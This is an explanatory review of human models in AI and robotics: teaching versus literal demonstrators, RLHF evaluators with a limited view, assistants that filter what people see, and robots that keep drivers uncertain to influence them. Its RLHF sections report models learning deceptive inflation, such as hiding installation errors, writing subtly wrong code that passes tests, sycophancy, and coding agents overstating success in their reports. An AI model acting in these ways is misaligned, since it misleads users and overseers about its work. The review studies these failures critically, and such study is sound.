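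Milli and Dragan suspected that people differ in how much they teach, even when they have the same instructions, so they checked which model fitted each participant better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those who were just playing, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. In a simulation where people followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time and the literal model otherwise, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

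In another model, the same person switches between teaching and just playing from one move to the next. An even mixture described the teachers far better than either pure model. If everyone mixed the two equally, the pedagogic robot would still be right 97% of the time. With each person's own mixture, its accuracy again fell to 90%, so differences between people reduced accuracy more than the mixing itself.

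This explains only part of the result, as Milli and Dragan acknowledge. At 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in unidentified ways that hurt the pedagogic robot more than the literal one.

The participants in the experiment believed they were teaching another person, and they might teach a robot differently. They also never saw what the learner had understood, so they could not correct a misunderstanding. All the data comes from one small task.

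### Predicting behaviour and inferring a goal

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic robot by giving it a more accurate model of people, the even mixture. This model predicted people's moves much better, but the robot was no better at working out the reward function. More accurate predictions didn't always help the merging car either, since wrong predictions sometimes led it to a better plan.

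A model can be better than another at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what they want. The proof uses a small invented dataset, shown here with drinks in place of the original symbols. A robot has nine records, each pairing someone's first move in the kitchen with the drink they turned out to want.

| They wanted | Opened the tea tin | Took a cup | Opened the coffee jar |
|---|---|---|---|
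| tea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| coffee | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A matches these records exactly. It predicts that someone who wants coffee will take a cup with probability 1/3 and open the jar with probability 2/3. Model B swaps these two probabilities. Both models make the same correct predictions for tea. Model A predicts better overall, since it makes the nine recorded moves four times as probable as model B does.

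Now the robot has to infer the drink from the move, and it treats tea and coffee as equally likely to begin with. The tin and the jar each settle the question under both models, so only the cup matters. Model A gives tea and coffee 1/2 each after a cup, while model B gives tea 1/3 and coffee 2/3. The person took a cup three times, once for tea and twice for coffee, so the probability each model gives to all the right answers is

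model A: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125

model B: 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.148

Model B infers the drink better. (The paper prints one 2/3 too many in the second line, which would reverse the result.)

The example depends on a second error, which Milli and Dragan don't discuss. The person wanted coffee twice as often as tea, but the robot assumes the two are equally likely, and model B's mistake happens to offset this error. If the robot started from the true proportions, model A, the better predictor, would score about 0.148 and model B 0.128. An accurate model can therefore lead to worse inferences when something else in the robot's reasoning is wrong, which is likely in practice.

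Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a tiny error in a human model can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, but their example relies on a specially constructed bias. They also give a more hopeful result: under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Improving the model then lowers the limit on the reward error, even though a given improvement may make a particular inference worse.

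### Do people learn more when they expect to be taught?

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) examines the same question with human observers, reusing the recordings from the coloured grid. Each observer watched one recording and judged which colours were safe. Some were told beforehand that the player was trying to show which colours were safe, and the rest were told nothing about the player's intentions.

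Observers who expected a lesson did slightly better, with about 1.14 times the odds of a correct answer. Watching a player who had actually been teaching helped more, multiplying the odds by about 1.5. The benefit of expecting a lesson did not differ significantly between recordings of teachers and of people just playing. The pedagogic robot's problem with literal people therefore didn't clearly appear in human observers, perhaps because they treated the instruction only as a hint.

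In a second experiment, 320 observers judged whether special tiles were likely to carry a player over a dangerous square. Real teaching again helped, but expecting a lesson made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that there was little room for improvement because the observers chose between only two answers.

The study also included computer observers, and those that expected teaching showed the same general pattern as people on the coloured grid. This result is more favourable to the pedagogic approach than Milli and Dragan's, but the two projects scored their observers differently. Ho and colleagues measured the probability that observers gave to the right answer for each colour, while Milli and Dragan counted how often the robot's single best guess was right about all three.

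### Letting the robot work out whether it is being taught

People often make it obvious when they are teaching. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which four-year-olds saw an adult place a block on some paper clips, which stuck to it. If the adult said "Look, watch this" beforehand, the children tried harder to pick up paper clips with similar blocks, even though those blocks weren't magnetic. They took the demonstration as a lesson about blocks of that kind.

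A robot could also look for signs of teaching. One of Ho and colleagues' computer observers estimated the probability that the player was teaching, and its estimates were significantly higher for the real teachers. The learner in *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022) uses a simpler test. If its tutor repeatedly avoids a common kind of ball, the learner treats this as a deliberate hint that those balls do not matter for the goal.

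In *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019), the robot infers how a person teaches together with what they are trying to teach, much as the robot in Ana's kitchen inferred her belief together with her goal. In the paper's example, a person points to a short screw, and the robot has to sort the rest into short and long. A careful teacher would choose a screw close to the cutoff between short and long, while someone else might pick any short screw.

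In simulations, this robot made fewer sorting mistakes than robots that assumed one style for everybody. It also did better over time when it started by treating the two styles as equally likely but 90% of the simulated people used the same one. But the simulated people always used one of the two styles on the robot's list. Real teachers departed from Milli and Dragan's models in ways that no such list included, and Losey and O'Malley did not test their method with real users.

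Taking people literally is also risky, because the literal model can be wrong about how they pursue a goal. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who heads for a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A robot that assumes they are noisily rational infers that they value the small reward nearly as much as the large one, or more. In simulations, this kind of wrong assumption harmed the robot's inferences much more than the irrationality itself did.

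How the robot models literal behaviour also matters. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a human model robust to an error if a robot using it is guaranteed to learn a reward function equivalent to the true one despite that error. According to the survey of human feedback, Skalse and Abate (2023) found that a model of perfectly optimal people is not robust to any error, while the Boltzmann model is robust to a range of them. A designer who chooses a literal robot for safety should therefore at least give it a model that allows for human mistakes.

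Milli and Dragan propose focusing on helping people teach, since a literal robot benefits from good teaching without having to recognize it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built a robot that does this. It compares several demonstrations and looks for aspects of the task that vary widely between them, which suggests that the person wasn't paying attention to those aspects. It then explains in ordinary language what it is unsure about and asks for a demonstration that addresses it. The robot recovered the person's reward function significantly better this way than when it asked at random or only watched. Because it asked for the next demonstration, the robot also has good reason to treat that demonstration as a lesson.

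## What happens when an AI system learns from a person who cannot see everything it does?

Developers often teach an AI system by having people judge its behaviour. In **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF), evaluators compare pairs of responses, or pairs of attempts at a task, and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the system to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. Companies have used versions of RLHF to train ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama.

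RLHF treats evaluators as if they saw everything the system did, much as the literal robot assumed that people were just doing the task. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when evaluators don't see everything. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT to look something up can rate the answer without seeing the web pages behind it, and a software assistant may do much of its work in the background.

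The problem also affects robots. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 project in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rated the wrong behaviour highly.

### What the evaluator thinks happened

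Let *s* be everything that happened during a task, and *G*(*s*) its total reward by the evaluator's own standards. Standard RLHF assumes that evaluators are Boltzmann-rational, choosing between two attempts by the exponential rule with *G* as the reward. If this is right, enough comparisons determine *G*, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

An evaluator with a limited view sees only an observation *o*, such as a log file, and has to guess what produced it. Lang and colleagues write *B*(*s* | *o*) for the probability that the evaluator gives to *s* after seeing *o*. The evaluator then judges *o* by its expected reward:

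judged value of *o* = sum over every possible *s* of *B*(*s* | *o*) × *G*(*s*)

The evaluator's choices follow the same exponential rule, with judged values in place of true ones. The human model represents the evaluator's beliefs as a **belief matrix** of probabilities, with a row for each thing the evaluator might see and a column for each thing that might have happened. Standard RLHF in effect assumes that all the probability in each row is on what really happened.

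When that assumption is false, the reward model learns the judged values, and training selects the policy that looks best to the evaluator. The plate-carrying robot misled its partner by planning around the partner's beliefs, but a system trained with RLHF can learn to mislead people without representing their beliefs, because training reinforces whatever earns good ratings.

### A failed installation and a silent log

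In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only the log. The drivers earn 1 point and CUDA another 10, while a failed CUDA installation loses 5. The assistant can also discard any error messages by adding a short instruction to the command. A hidden failure loses 1 point more than a visible one, because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

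A successful installation appears in the log either way. If the log reports the drivers and then nothing, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. Suppose the evaluator thinks these are equally likely. The judged value of the silent log is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2

A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so silence looks 2 points better, even though a hidden failure is really worth −5.

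The table shows the average value of each policy. "Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log shows nothing.

| Chance that CUDA installs | What the assistant does | True value | Judged value at 50% suspicion | Judged value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | tries CUDA, shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
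| 50% | tries CUDA, hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | tries CUDA, shows errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | tries CUDA, hides errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When CUDA installs half the time, the best policy is to try it and show any errors. An evaluator with 50% suspicion trains the assistant to hide them instead. This evaluator isn't especially gullible and never assumes that CUDA is working. Hiding errors looks better as long as

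1 − 6 × suspicion > −4, which means suspicion < 5/6

so even someone who thinks that four out of five silent logs conceal a failure would still reward concealment. The threshold depends on how much the evaluator minds being kept in the dark. If a hidden failure cost no more than a visible one, any doubt at all would be enough to make hiding pay.

Making the evaluator more suspicious solves the problem only when CUDA is likely enough to install. If the chance of success is 10%, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But stopping leaves a log with no CUDA output, which a very suspicious evaluator takes as a sign of hidden errors. Training then produces an assistant that attempts the installation anyway and leaves any errors visible, so that the evaluator won't suspect it of hiding them. No level of suspicion leads to the right policy here, because hiding errors produces the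 same log as stopping when CUDA fails to install and a better-looking one when it succeeds.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error. The overestimation error is the amount by which the judged value of what happened exceeds its true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero when the evaluator errs in the other direction. They then compare a policy with a reference policy, using averages over everything each policy might do:

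- A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy and looks better to the evaluator.
- A policy shows **overjustification** if it has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy and is truly worse.

In the example with a 50% chance of success and 50% suspicion, hiding errors raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5. This counts as deceptive inflation whether or not the assistant intends it. In the example with a 10% chance of success and 90% suspicion, making the attempt lowers the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0 but also lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, which informs the supervisor but leaves no time to plan the next steps.

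Their main theorem compares a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best with one that looks best but isn't. Relative to the truly best policy, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is an identity that holds for any policy:

judged value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy that looks best has a higher judged value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so the difference between its judged and true values is larger. It must therefore involve more overestimation or less underestimation than the truly best policy.

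The theorem requires the same events to produce the same observation every time. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who follows the exponential rule, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic, since real people are less consistent. It further assumes that the evaluator doesn't know how the assistant behaves. An ideal reasoner who knew the assistant's exact policy would judge it correctly on average, even without looking at the log. The theorem does not establish how large the harm is. Hiding errors in the 50% case loses only half a point.

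In a second example, the evaluator takes a log without errors as a sign of success. The assistant has installed the programming language Python and may also install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful installation adds nothing to it. The assistant can instead request a long log that reports success, but this carries a 1-point penalty because the evaluator has to read it. Installing NumPy earns 5 points if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, and it succeeds half the time. The best policy is to install NumPy with the default log.

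If the evaluator thinks a silent log has a 90% chance of meaning success, doing nothing looks worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, so the trained assistant skips installing NumPy. If they put the chance at only 10%, the assistant installs NumPy with the long log that nobody wants. The threshold is 30%, and an evaluator who puts the chance any higher trains the assistant to do nothing.

### Do language models learn to look good?

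These examples have only a handful of states, and Lang and colleagues chose them to isolate the effect. Language models give more direct evidence that training on human judgement can produce it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how accurately people evaluated a model's answers, which were known to be right or wrong, before and after ordinary RLHF. On programming tasks, the trained model learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for. Nobody had designed the rewards to encourage this, whereas earlier experiments on misleading models had often used rewards that researchers made easy to exploit.

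*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured ratings and misleading language in the same models. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). People rating a sales pitch cannot see whether the seller checked the claims, so an unverified claim can raise the rating as much as a verified one.

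The best-known case from a deployed system is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The updated model agreed and gave praise too readily. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's later explanation that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

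OpenAI withdrew the update after three days. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, the company's usual evaluations and small-scale user tests had not revealed a problem, although some expert testers had been uneasy about the model's style. The user tests were poorly suited to finding the problem because they used thumbs-up ratings as one measure of success, and the model had learned to earn those ratings.

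GPT-4o fits the theory only loosely. Users could read every word of its replies, but when they rated a reply, they could not tell whether the praise was deserved or where the advice would lead. OpenAI also blames a combination of changes, including one to the model's memory, so the ratings were not the only cause.

Coding agents are closer to the installation example, because people often rely on an agent's own account of its work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected cases in which a user challenged something an agent had reported and the agent admitted it was inaccurate or unsupported. In one case, a user asked an agent to fix missing-table errors in a database. The agent changed the code and said this had solved the problem, but the user checked and found that it hadn't. Of the 339 false or unsupported claims in the collection, 69.3%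 overstated how well the task had gone. The rest misreported what the agent had observed, misattributed evidence or gave faulty technical explanations.

That proportion is consistent with a tendency to look good, but it is weak evidence of the cause. An agent could overstate its success because raters rewarded confident reports, or because it never ran the test that would have exposed the failure. The collection also omits every false claim that no user noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents make false claims. These missing cases matter most if training does favour claims that people don't check.

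### How much does an accurate belief model help?

Correcting a system's wrong assumption about evaluators may not be enough. Lang and colleagues consider a system that is given the evaluator's exact belief matrix and unlimited feedback, and it may still be unable to infer what the evaluator wants.

The feedback determines only the judged value of each observation, up to a constant. Two sets of rewards that give every observation the same judged value will produce identical feedback. In symbols, a candidate *G̃* fits the feedback if

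*G̃* = *G* + *G′* + constant, with *B* × *G′* = 0

where *G′* is a total reward that some set of rewards for individual states could produce. Lang and colleagues call the collection of all such *G′* the **ambiguity**. If zero is the only member, the feedback settles the goal. Otherwise no learning method can choose among the candidates without further information.

The CUDA example has a large ambiguity because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the instruction that hides errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, their feedback shows only that the two kinds of success are worth 10 points on average. Both could be worth 10, but a success with errors showing could also be worth 0 and one with errors hidden 20. A system that learned the second pair of values would hide errors, even with a perfect model of what the evaluator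 believes.

In the NumPy example, the ambiguity disappears. The evaluator can interpret all the other logs with certainty, and together they show that stopping after Python adds no points. If the evaluator values a silent log at 4.5 points and thinks it means success 90% of the time, a quiet success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 points.

Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they chose. One version of the system used standard RLHF, and the other used the evaluator's belief matrix.

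| Task | Chance of success | What the evaluator makes of silence | Standard RLHF | With the belief matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | hides errors | hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | tries CUDA, shows errors | stops after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | skips NumPy | installs with the default log (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | installs with the long log | installs with the default log (best) |

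Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while using the belief matrix led to it in three of four cases. The one failure was in a CUDA case, where the ambiguity makes failure expected. The same ambiguity affects the other CUDA case, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. They also describe an example in which some goals that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF would, so an accurate belief model does not guarantee improvement.

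No developer will know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, when the ambiguity vanishes, a small enough error in the belief matrix causes an error in the inferred rewards that is at most proportional to it. The constant of proportionality can be large, however. Suppose that, in a calculation based on the NumPy example, the system overestimates by 10 percentage points how often the evaluator reads silence as success. If the true figure is 80%, the system infers that a quiet success is worth 4 / 0.9, or about 4.4 points instead of 5. If the true figure is 10%, it infers 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 points, half the correct value.

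Developers could also reduce the need for a belief model. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements from a limited view with a few expensive ones from a full view. Another suggestion is to let evaluators question the system about what it did, but ensuring that its answers are truthful remains an unsolved problem.

### Modelling what evaluators notice

A belief matrix for a real task would need a column for every sequence of events that could have taken place. Lang and Forré point out that nobody forms beliefs like that. They propose describing an evaluator's belief by **features**, which are the properties of behaviour that the evaluator cares about, such as whether a program is valid, simple or secure. Each feature has a true strength in whatever the system did, and a strength that the evaluator believes it has:

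true value = sum over features of (true strength × reward for that feature)

judged value = sum over features of (believed strength × reward for that feature)

The two formulas share the same rewards. Given what the evaluator believed, the system can work out the rewards from the ratings and then apply them to what really happened. In the robot hand example, a good rating would count in favour of holding the ball, because the evaluator thought they saw the hand holding it.

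This works in general only if the ratings contain enough information about every feature. Lang and Forré call a belief model **complete** if it leaves no ambiguity about the true value of any behaviour. One way to guarantee completeness is to make the observations varied enough that some weighted sum of the believed strengths reproduces the true strengths of every possible behaviour. The evaluator may still overlook a problem in many cases, but must notice each kind of problem at least some of the time.

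Their example concerns security flaws in code. An evaluator rates several pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluator values valid code at 5 points and a vulnerability at −10. They rate the flawed code at 5 because they see only that it is valid. If they never notice a vulnerability in any of the code, their ratings contain no information about how they feel about vulnerabilities, and a reward function that gives extra points for vulnerabilities fits the ratings as well as the true one. But if they also spot a vulnerability in another piece of valid code and rate it at −5, a system that knows what they noticed in each case can infer that a vulnerability lowers the value by 10 points, and correct the earlier rating from 5 to −5.

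This still requires knowing the evaluator's features and beliefs, so Lang and Forré prove that an approximate model is enough if it **covers** the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of goal and feedback that the true one can. If the approximate model is also complete, the system can recover the goal without knowing how the evaluator really thinks.

They suggest building such a model from a large AI model, whose internal activations would stand in for the human features. One copy would process everything the system did, while a second would process the evaluator's observations and should respond as the evaluator would. Developers would fit a simple scoring rule to the second copy's activations so that it reproduces the human ratings, then apply it to the first copy's activations to score the full behaviour.

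The difficulty is getting a capable model to miss what a person would miss. If the evaluator lacks information, developers could show the model only what the evaluator saw. This is ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model learns from the evaluator's log instead of the complete record. If the evaluator has the information but doesn't understand it, Lang and Forré suggest either prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version of the same model.

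They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and say its "most precarious assumption" is that such a stand-in for the evaluator can be built. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing what its activations represent. Other researchers have found that activations can sometimes reveal that a statement is false even while the model asserts it. The scoring rule also works only if the activations represent human concepts in a simple, linear way. The proof no longer applies to typical AI models when evaluators compare pairs of responses instead of scoring them, as they usually do in RLHF. The paper reports no experiments. GPT-5's results on the stories about mouldy Pringles add to the doubt, because it often identified that a person was unaware of something and still predicted that they would act on it.

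### Assistants that control what a person sees

Another remedy is to reward an assistant for actual outcomes rather than apparent ones. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that has exactly the same reward as the person, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but where neither can see everything.

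In this setting, an assistant can have a reason to reveal errors. Suppose it tries to install CUDA with logging off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if CUDA is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would score −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and scores 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person runs the experiment only when CUDA is working, and the average score rises to 0.5. An error message that would have brought the assistant a bad rating under RLHF is useful here because it stops the person from running the experiment without CUDA.

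The assistant may still have reasons to hide things. Emmons and colleagues say an action **interferes with observations** if it gives the person less information than another available action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. They find three situations in which the best assistant does this.

The assistant may know something that it cannot tell the person. If a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with their other software, it does best to remove the incompatible ones from the list. It would not need to do this if it could tell the person which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues still expect such cases in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

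An AI assistant may also try to learn what a person prefers. Suppose someone has to choose between two computers, both with ordinary processors. The assistant can make one appear to be built around graphics chips, see which one the person picks, and use the answer when it schedules their later jobs. This gives the person a false description of their options, and it is unnecessary if they can state their preferences or are willing to use their choices as signals.

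Finally, the assistant may expect the person to make mistakes. For example, a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth nothing, and the right one is worth either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is right and how much it is worth, while a short summary shows only which is right. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who reads the summary compares an average of 4 points with 0, and chooses correctly 98% of the time. After reading the manual, they choose correctly 99.9% of the time when the right setting is worth 7 points, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. On average, they earn 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

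That result depends entirely on the human model. In the formula, people are careless whenever little is at stake, but a real reader might take as much care over 1 point as over 4. If so, the assistant would be withholding information for no benefit. The difference is also tiny, and a person might prefer to know what they were choosing between.

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" instead of "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. For example, a person who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Without that knowledge, the person will still pick a version that works, but may think the others are unavailable.

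## What happens when people adapt to a robot that plans around them?

A robot's model of a person can be right at first and become wrong because the robot acts on it. Suppose an autonomous car predicts that a driver will slow down if it merges in front of them. The first time, the driver does. But after a few more mornings on the same road, the driver has learned what the car does and speeds up as soon as it drifts towards their lane.

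An invented example shows what this can cost. The driver gives way with probability 0.9 at the first meeting. Each time the car merges in front of them, the probability falls by 0.1, and each time the car waits, it rises by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.9. A merge earns the car 2 points if the driver gives way and loses it 3 points if they don't. Waiting earns nothing. If *p* is the probability that the driver gives way, a single merge is worth making if

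2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 0.6

Three cars with different human models would do this over ten meetings:

| What the car assumes | What it does | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| the driver always gives way 90% of the time | merges every time | −7.5 |
| the driver has changed, but only the current meeting matters | merges whenever *p* is above 0.6 | 4.5 |
| the driver will change in response to each merge | merges at every other meeting, and at the last | 8.5 |

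The first car predicts that it will earn 15 points. The third does best because it passes up some good chances to merge, which keeps the driver willing to give way. But another driver might adapt in the opposite way, pushing past a car that often waits and giving way to one that always merges, in which case the best plan is to merge every time. The car therefore needs to model how a driver's behaviour changes as well as what it is now.

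*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) calls a human model **static** if it assumes that a person always responds to the robot in the same way, or always changes by the same rule. A **dynamic** model allows the rule to change too. The trusting model from the plate example is static because it assumes the person always learns from the robot's actions in the same way.

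Researchers still use fixed models. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) describes drivers in a simulator with a response map, a rule that gives the driver's action as a function of what the autonomous car does. Drivers responded significantly differently to cars that yielded, cars that didn't and cars that reacted to them. A map fitted to drivers' first encounters with a car could fail once they learn which kind it is.

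### Drivers who learned not to yield

To find out how long a static model stays accurate, Sagheb and colleagues had 45 people online and 10 in person share simulated roads with an autonomous car. Each participant met the car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car treated every meeting as a new nested problem in which the driver would respond optimally to its plan. The team rewarded the car for slowing the driver down and penalised it for collisions. Participants earned points for moving forward and avoiding collisions. Those online watched the start of each meeting and chose whether to yield or pass, while those in person drove with a steering wheel and pedals.

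The car influenced people well at first, but by the last meeting, online participants chose to pass significantly more often on the highway and at the intersection, and in-person drivers got significantly further along the road in both settings. At the roundabout, the online participants' choices did not change significantly. They had rarely yielded there from the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. The in-person drivers, however, got significantly further there by the end, and the statistical evidence of a change was stronger than in the other two settings.

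The in-person drivers had first practised on empty roads until they scored like experts, so improved control of the car probably explains little of the change. But they had not practised around other vehicles, and the study had no comparison group that repeatedly met a car not designed to slow them down. Some of the change could therefore come from ordinary practice at driving near another car.

### Making the robot harder to anticipate

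Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, first reported these results and proposed a remedy: make it harder for people to learn what the robot will do. They tried three ways of doing this. The robot could add random noise to its actions, it could earn a bonus for following unfamiliar paths, or it could earn a bonus for leaving people unsure about what it wants. The third version changes the robot's objective to

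task reward + λ × entropy of the person's belief

**Entropy** measures uncertainty, and λ sets how much the robot values it. If someone thinks a drone is equally likely to care or not care about avoiding a collision, their belief has an entropy of 1 bit. If they are 90% sure that it cares, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, so the robot gains by making them less sure. The 2022 paper calls this misleading people. Unlike the plate-carrying robot, which gave its partner a specific false belief, this robot tries to keep people from forming an accurate one.

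In simulations, the third version slowed all five types of simulated driver significantly more than the original car or the noisy one did. The team then tested it with 11 people and a drone. Participants walked back and forth across a room to collect blocks for a tower, and the drone crossed their path 25 times with each of two controllers. The original controller made the drone back away whenever someone came within a fixed distance. The unpredictable controller switched at random between making it back away early and having it hold its course until the person was close.

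The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time reversing than the original drone. People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the original drone, but the increase in that drone's reversing time was not significant. Uncertainty may not fully explain the difference between the drones, because a drone that sometimes keeps coming gives people an immediate reason to stop, whatever they believe about why it does so. The team recorded how long the drone reversed, which does not show how much it delayed the walkers or how they felt about it.

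### Estimating how a person changes

In their 2025 paper, Sagheb and colleagues present a more general remedy. The robot treats both the person's current strategy and the way it changes as hidden quantities, and estimates them while planning over many encounters. It works as follows:

1. **Current strategy, *z*.** This describes how the person is behaving now, for example whether they are driving defensively or aggressively. The robot uses it to predict their next action.
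2. **Rule for changing strategy, *φ*.** One driver might slow down after the robot merges, while another speeds up.
3. **Change in the rule.** After enough merges, a driver who used to slow down may start speeding up, so *φ* can change as well.
4. **Estimation.** The robot can see where the cars are, but not *z* or *φ*. It keeps a probability distribution over both and updates it when the person acts.
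5. **Planning.** The robot looks for the policy with the highest total reward over all the encounters, taking into account how its actions affect the cars' positions, the person's strategy and the rule.

If *s* is the physical situation, *a* the robot's action and *h* the person's, the human model has three parts:

*h* = π(*s*, *z*)

next *z* = *g*(*s*, *a*, *h*, *z*, *φ*)

next *φ* = *k*(*s*, *a*, *h*, *φ*)

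Here *π*, *g* and *k* are functions that the designer chooses or the robot learns. Keeping *φ* constant gives the older methods in which people change strategy by a fixed rule. Leaving *φ* out and letting the person respond to the robot's whole plan gives the nested problem. With all three parts, the robot may also choose an action because the person's reaction will reveal how they adapt.

The full problem is usually too large to solve exactly. One approximation samples possible futures, while a simpler one looks ahead to a single update of the robot's belief. The simpler one leads to the same uncertainty bonus as in the 2022 paper. The 2025 paper reports the same drone experiment as a test of it, so the two papers provide only one drone study.

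In one simulation, the driver became more aggressive if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six meetings, and more cautious after a crash. Over 100 meetings, the car with the dynamic model slowed this driver more and had fewer collisions than the car with the static model. The robot's model already allowed for such a switch, so the simulation shows the value of planning for a kind of change that the designers anticipated.

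The team then recruited 20 people to drive alongside three cars: one with a static model, one with the same model plus random noise, and one with the new planner. Each participant met each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. They learned to get round the first two cars but made significantly less progress with the third. The third car had significantly fewer collisions than either of the others at the intersection, and about as many as the noisy car on the highway. Participants found the third car harder to predict and felt they had to change their driving more for it.

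### Were the drivers better off?

The reward functions help explain why drivers in the first study learned to stop yielding. Driving faster raised the participant's score and lowered the robot's reward by the same amount, so apart from avoiding collisions, which were bad for both, the robot could gain only at the driver's expense. Drivers who stopped yielding were getting better at the task the team had given them.

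In the study with 20 drivers, people on the highway made less progress with the new planner than with the noisy car and had no fewer collisions, so they were worse off by the standards of the game. The result at the intersection is harder to judge because the team measured progress and collisions separately and did not compare drivers' total scores. Drivers lost 100 points for each collision, so fewer crashes could have made up for the lost progress.

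Sagheb and colleagues motivate their work with an autonomous car that slows a speeding driver to a safe speed, which could protect other people on the road. But the robot's reward in the experiments contained no speed limit. The robot received as much reward for slowing a careful driver as for slowing a reckless one, and would have received even more if the driver had reversed. The experiments also had no other road users who could benefit.

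In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, gave the car the more ordinary goal of merging into the driver's lane. They also asked people how they felt about the car. Thirty participants each met three versions of the car 20 times. The first behaved transparently and signalled that it would accommodate the driver. The second tried to keep the driver uncertain. The third switched between these two styles, becoming unpredictable if fewer than 60% of its recent merges had succeeded or if the driver seemed to expect it to yield.

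| Median rating (7-point scale) | Transparent car | Unpredictable car | Switching car |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| I felt comfortable driving alongside it | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Drivers took advantage of the transparent car and made more progress against it over time. The switching car held them back about as well as the unpredictable one, and they trusted it significantly more. However, they were significantly less comfortable with it than with the transparent car. Mun and colleagues accept this loss of comfort in exchange for lasting influence.

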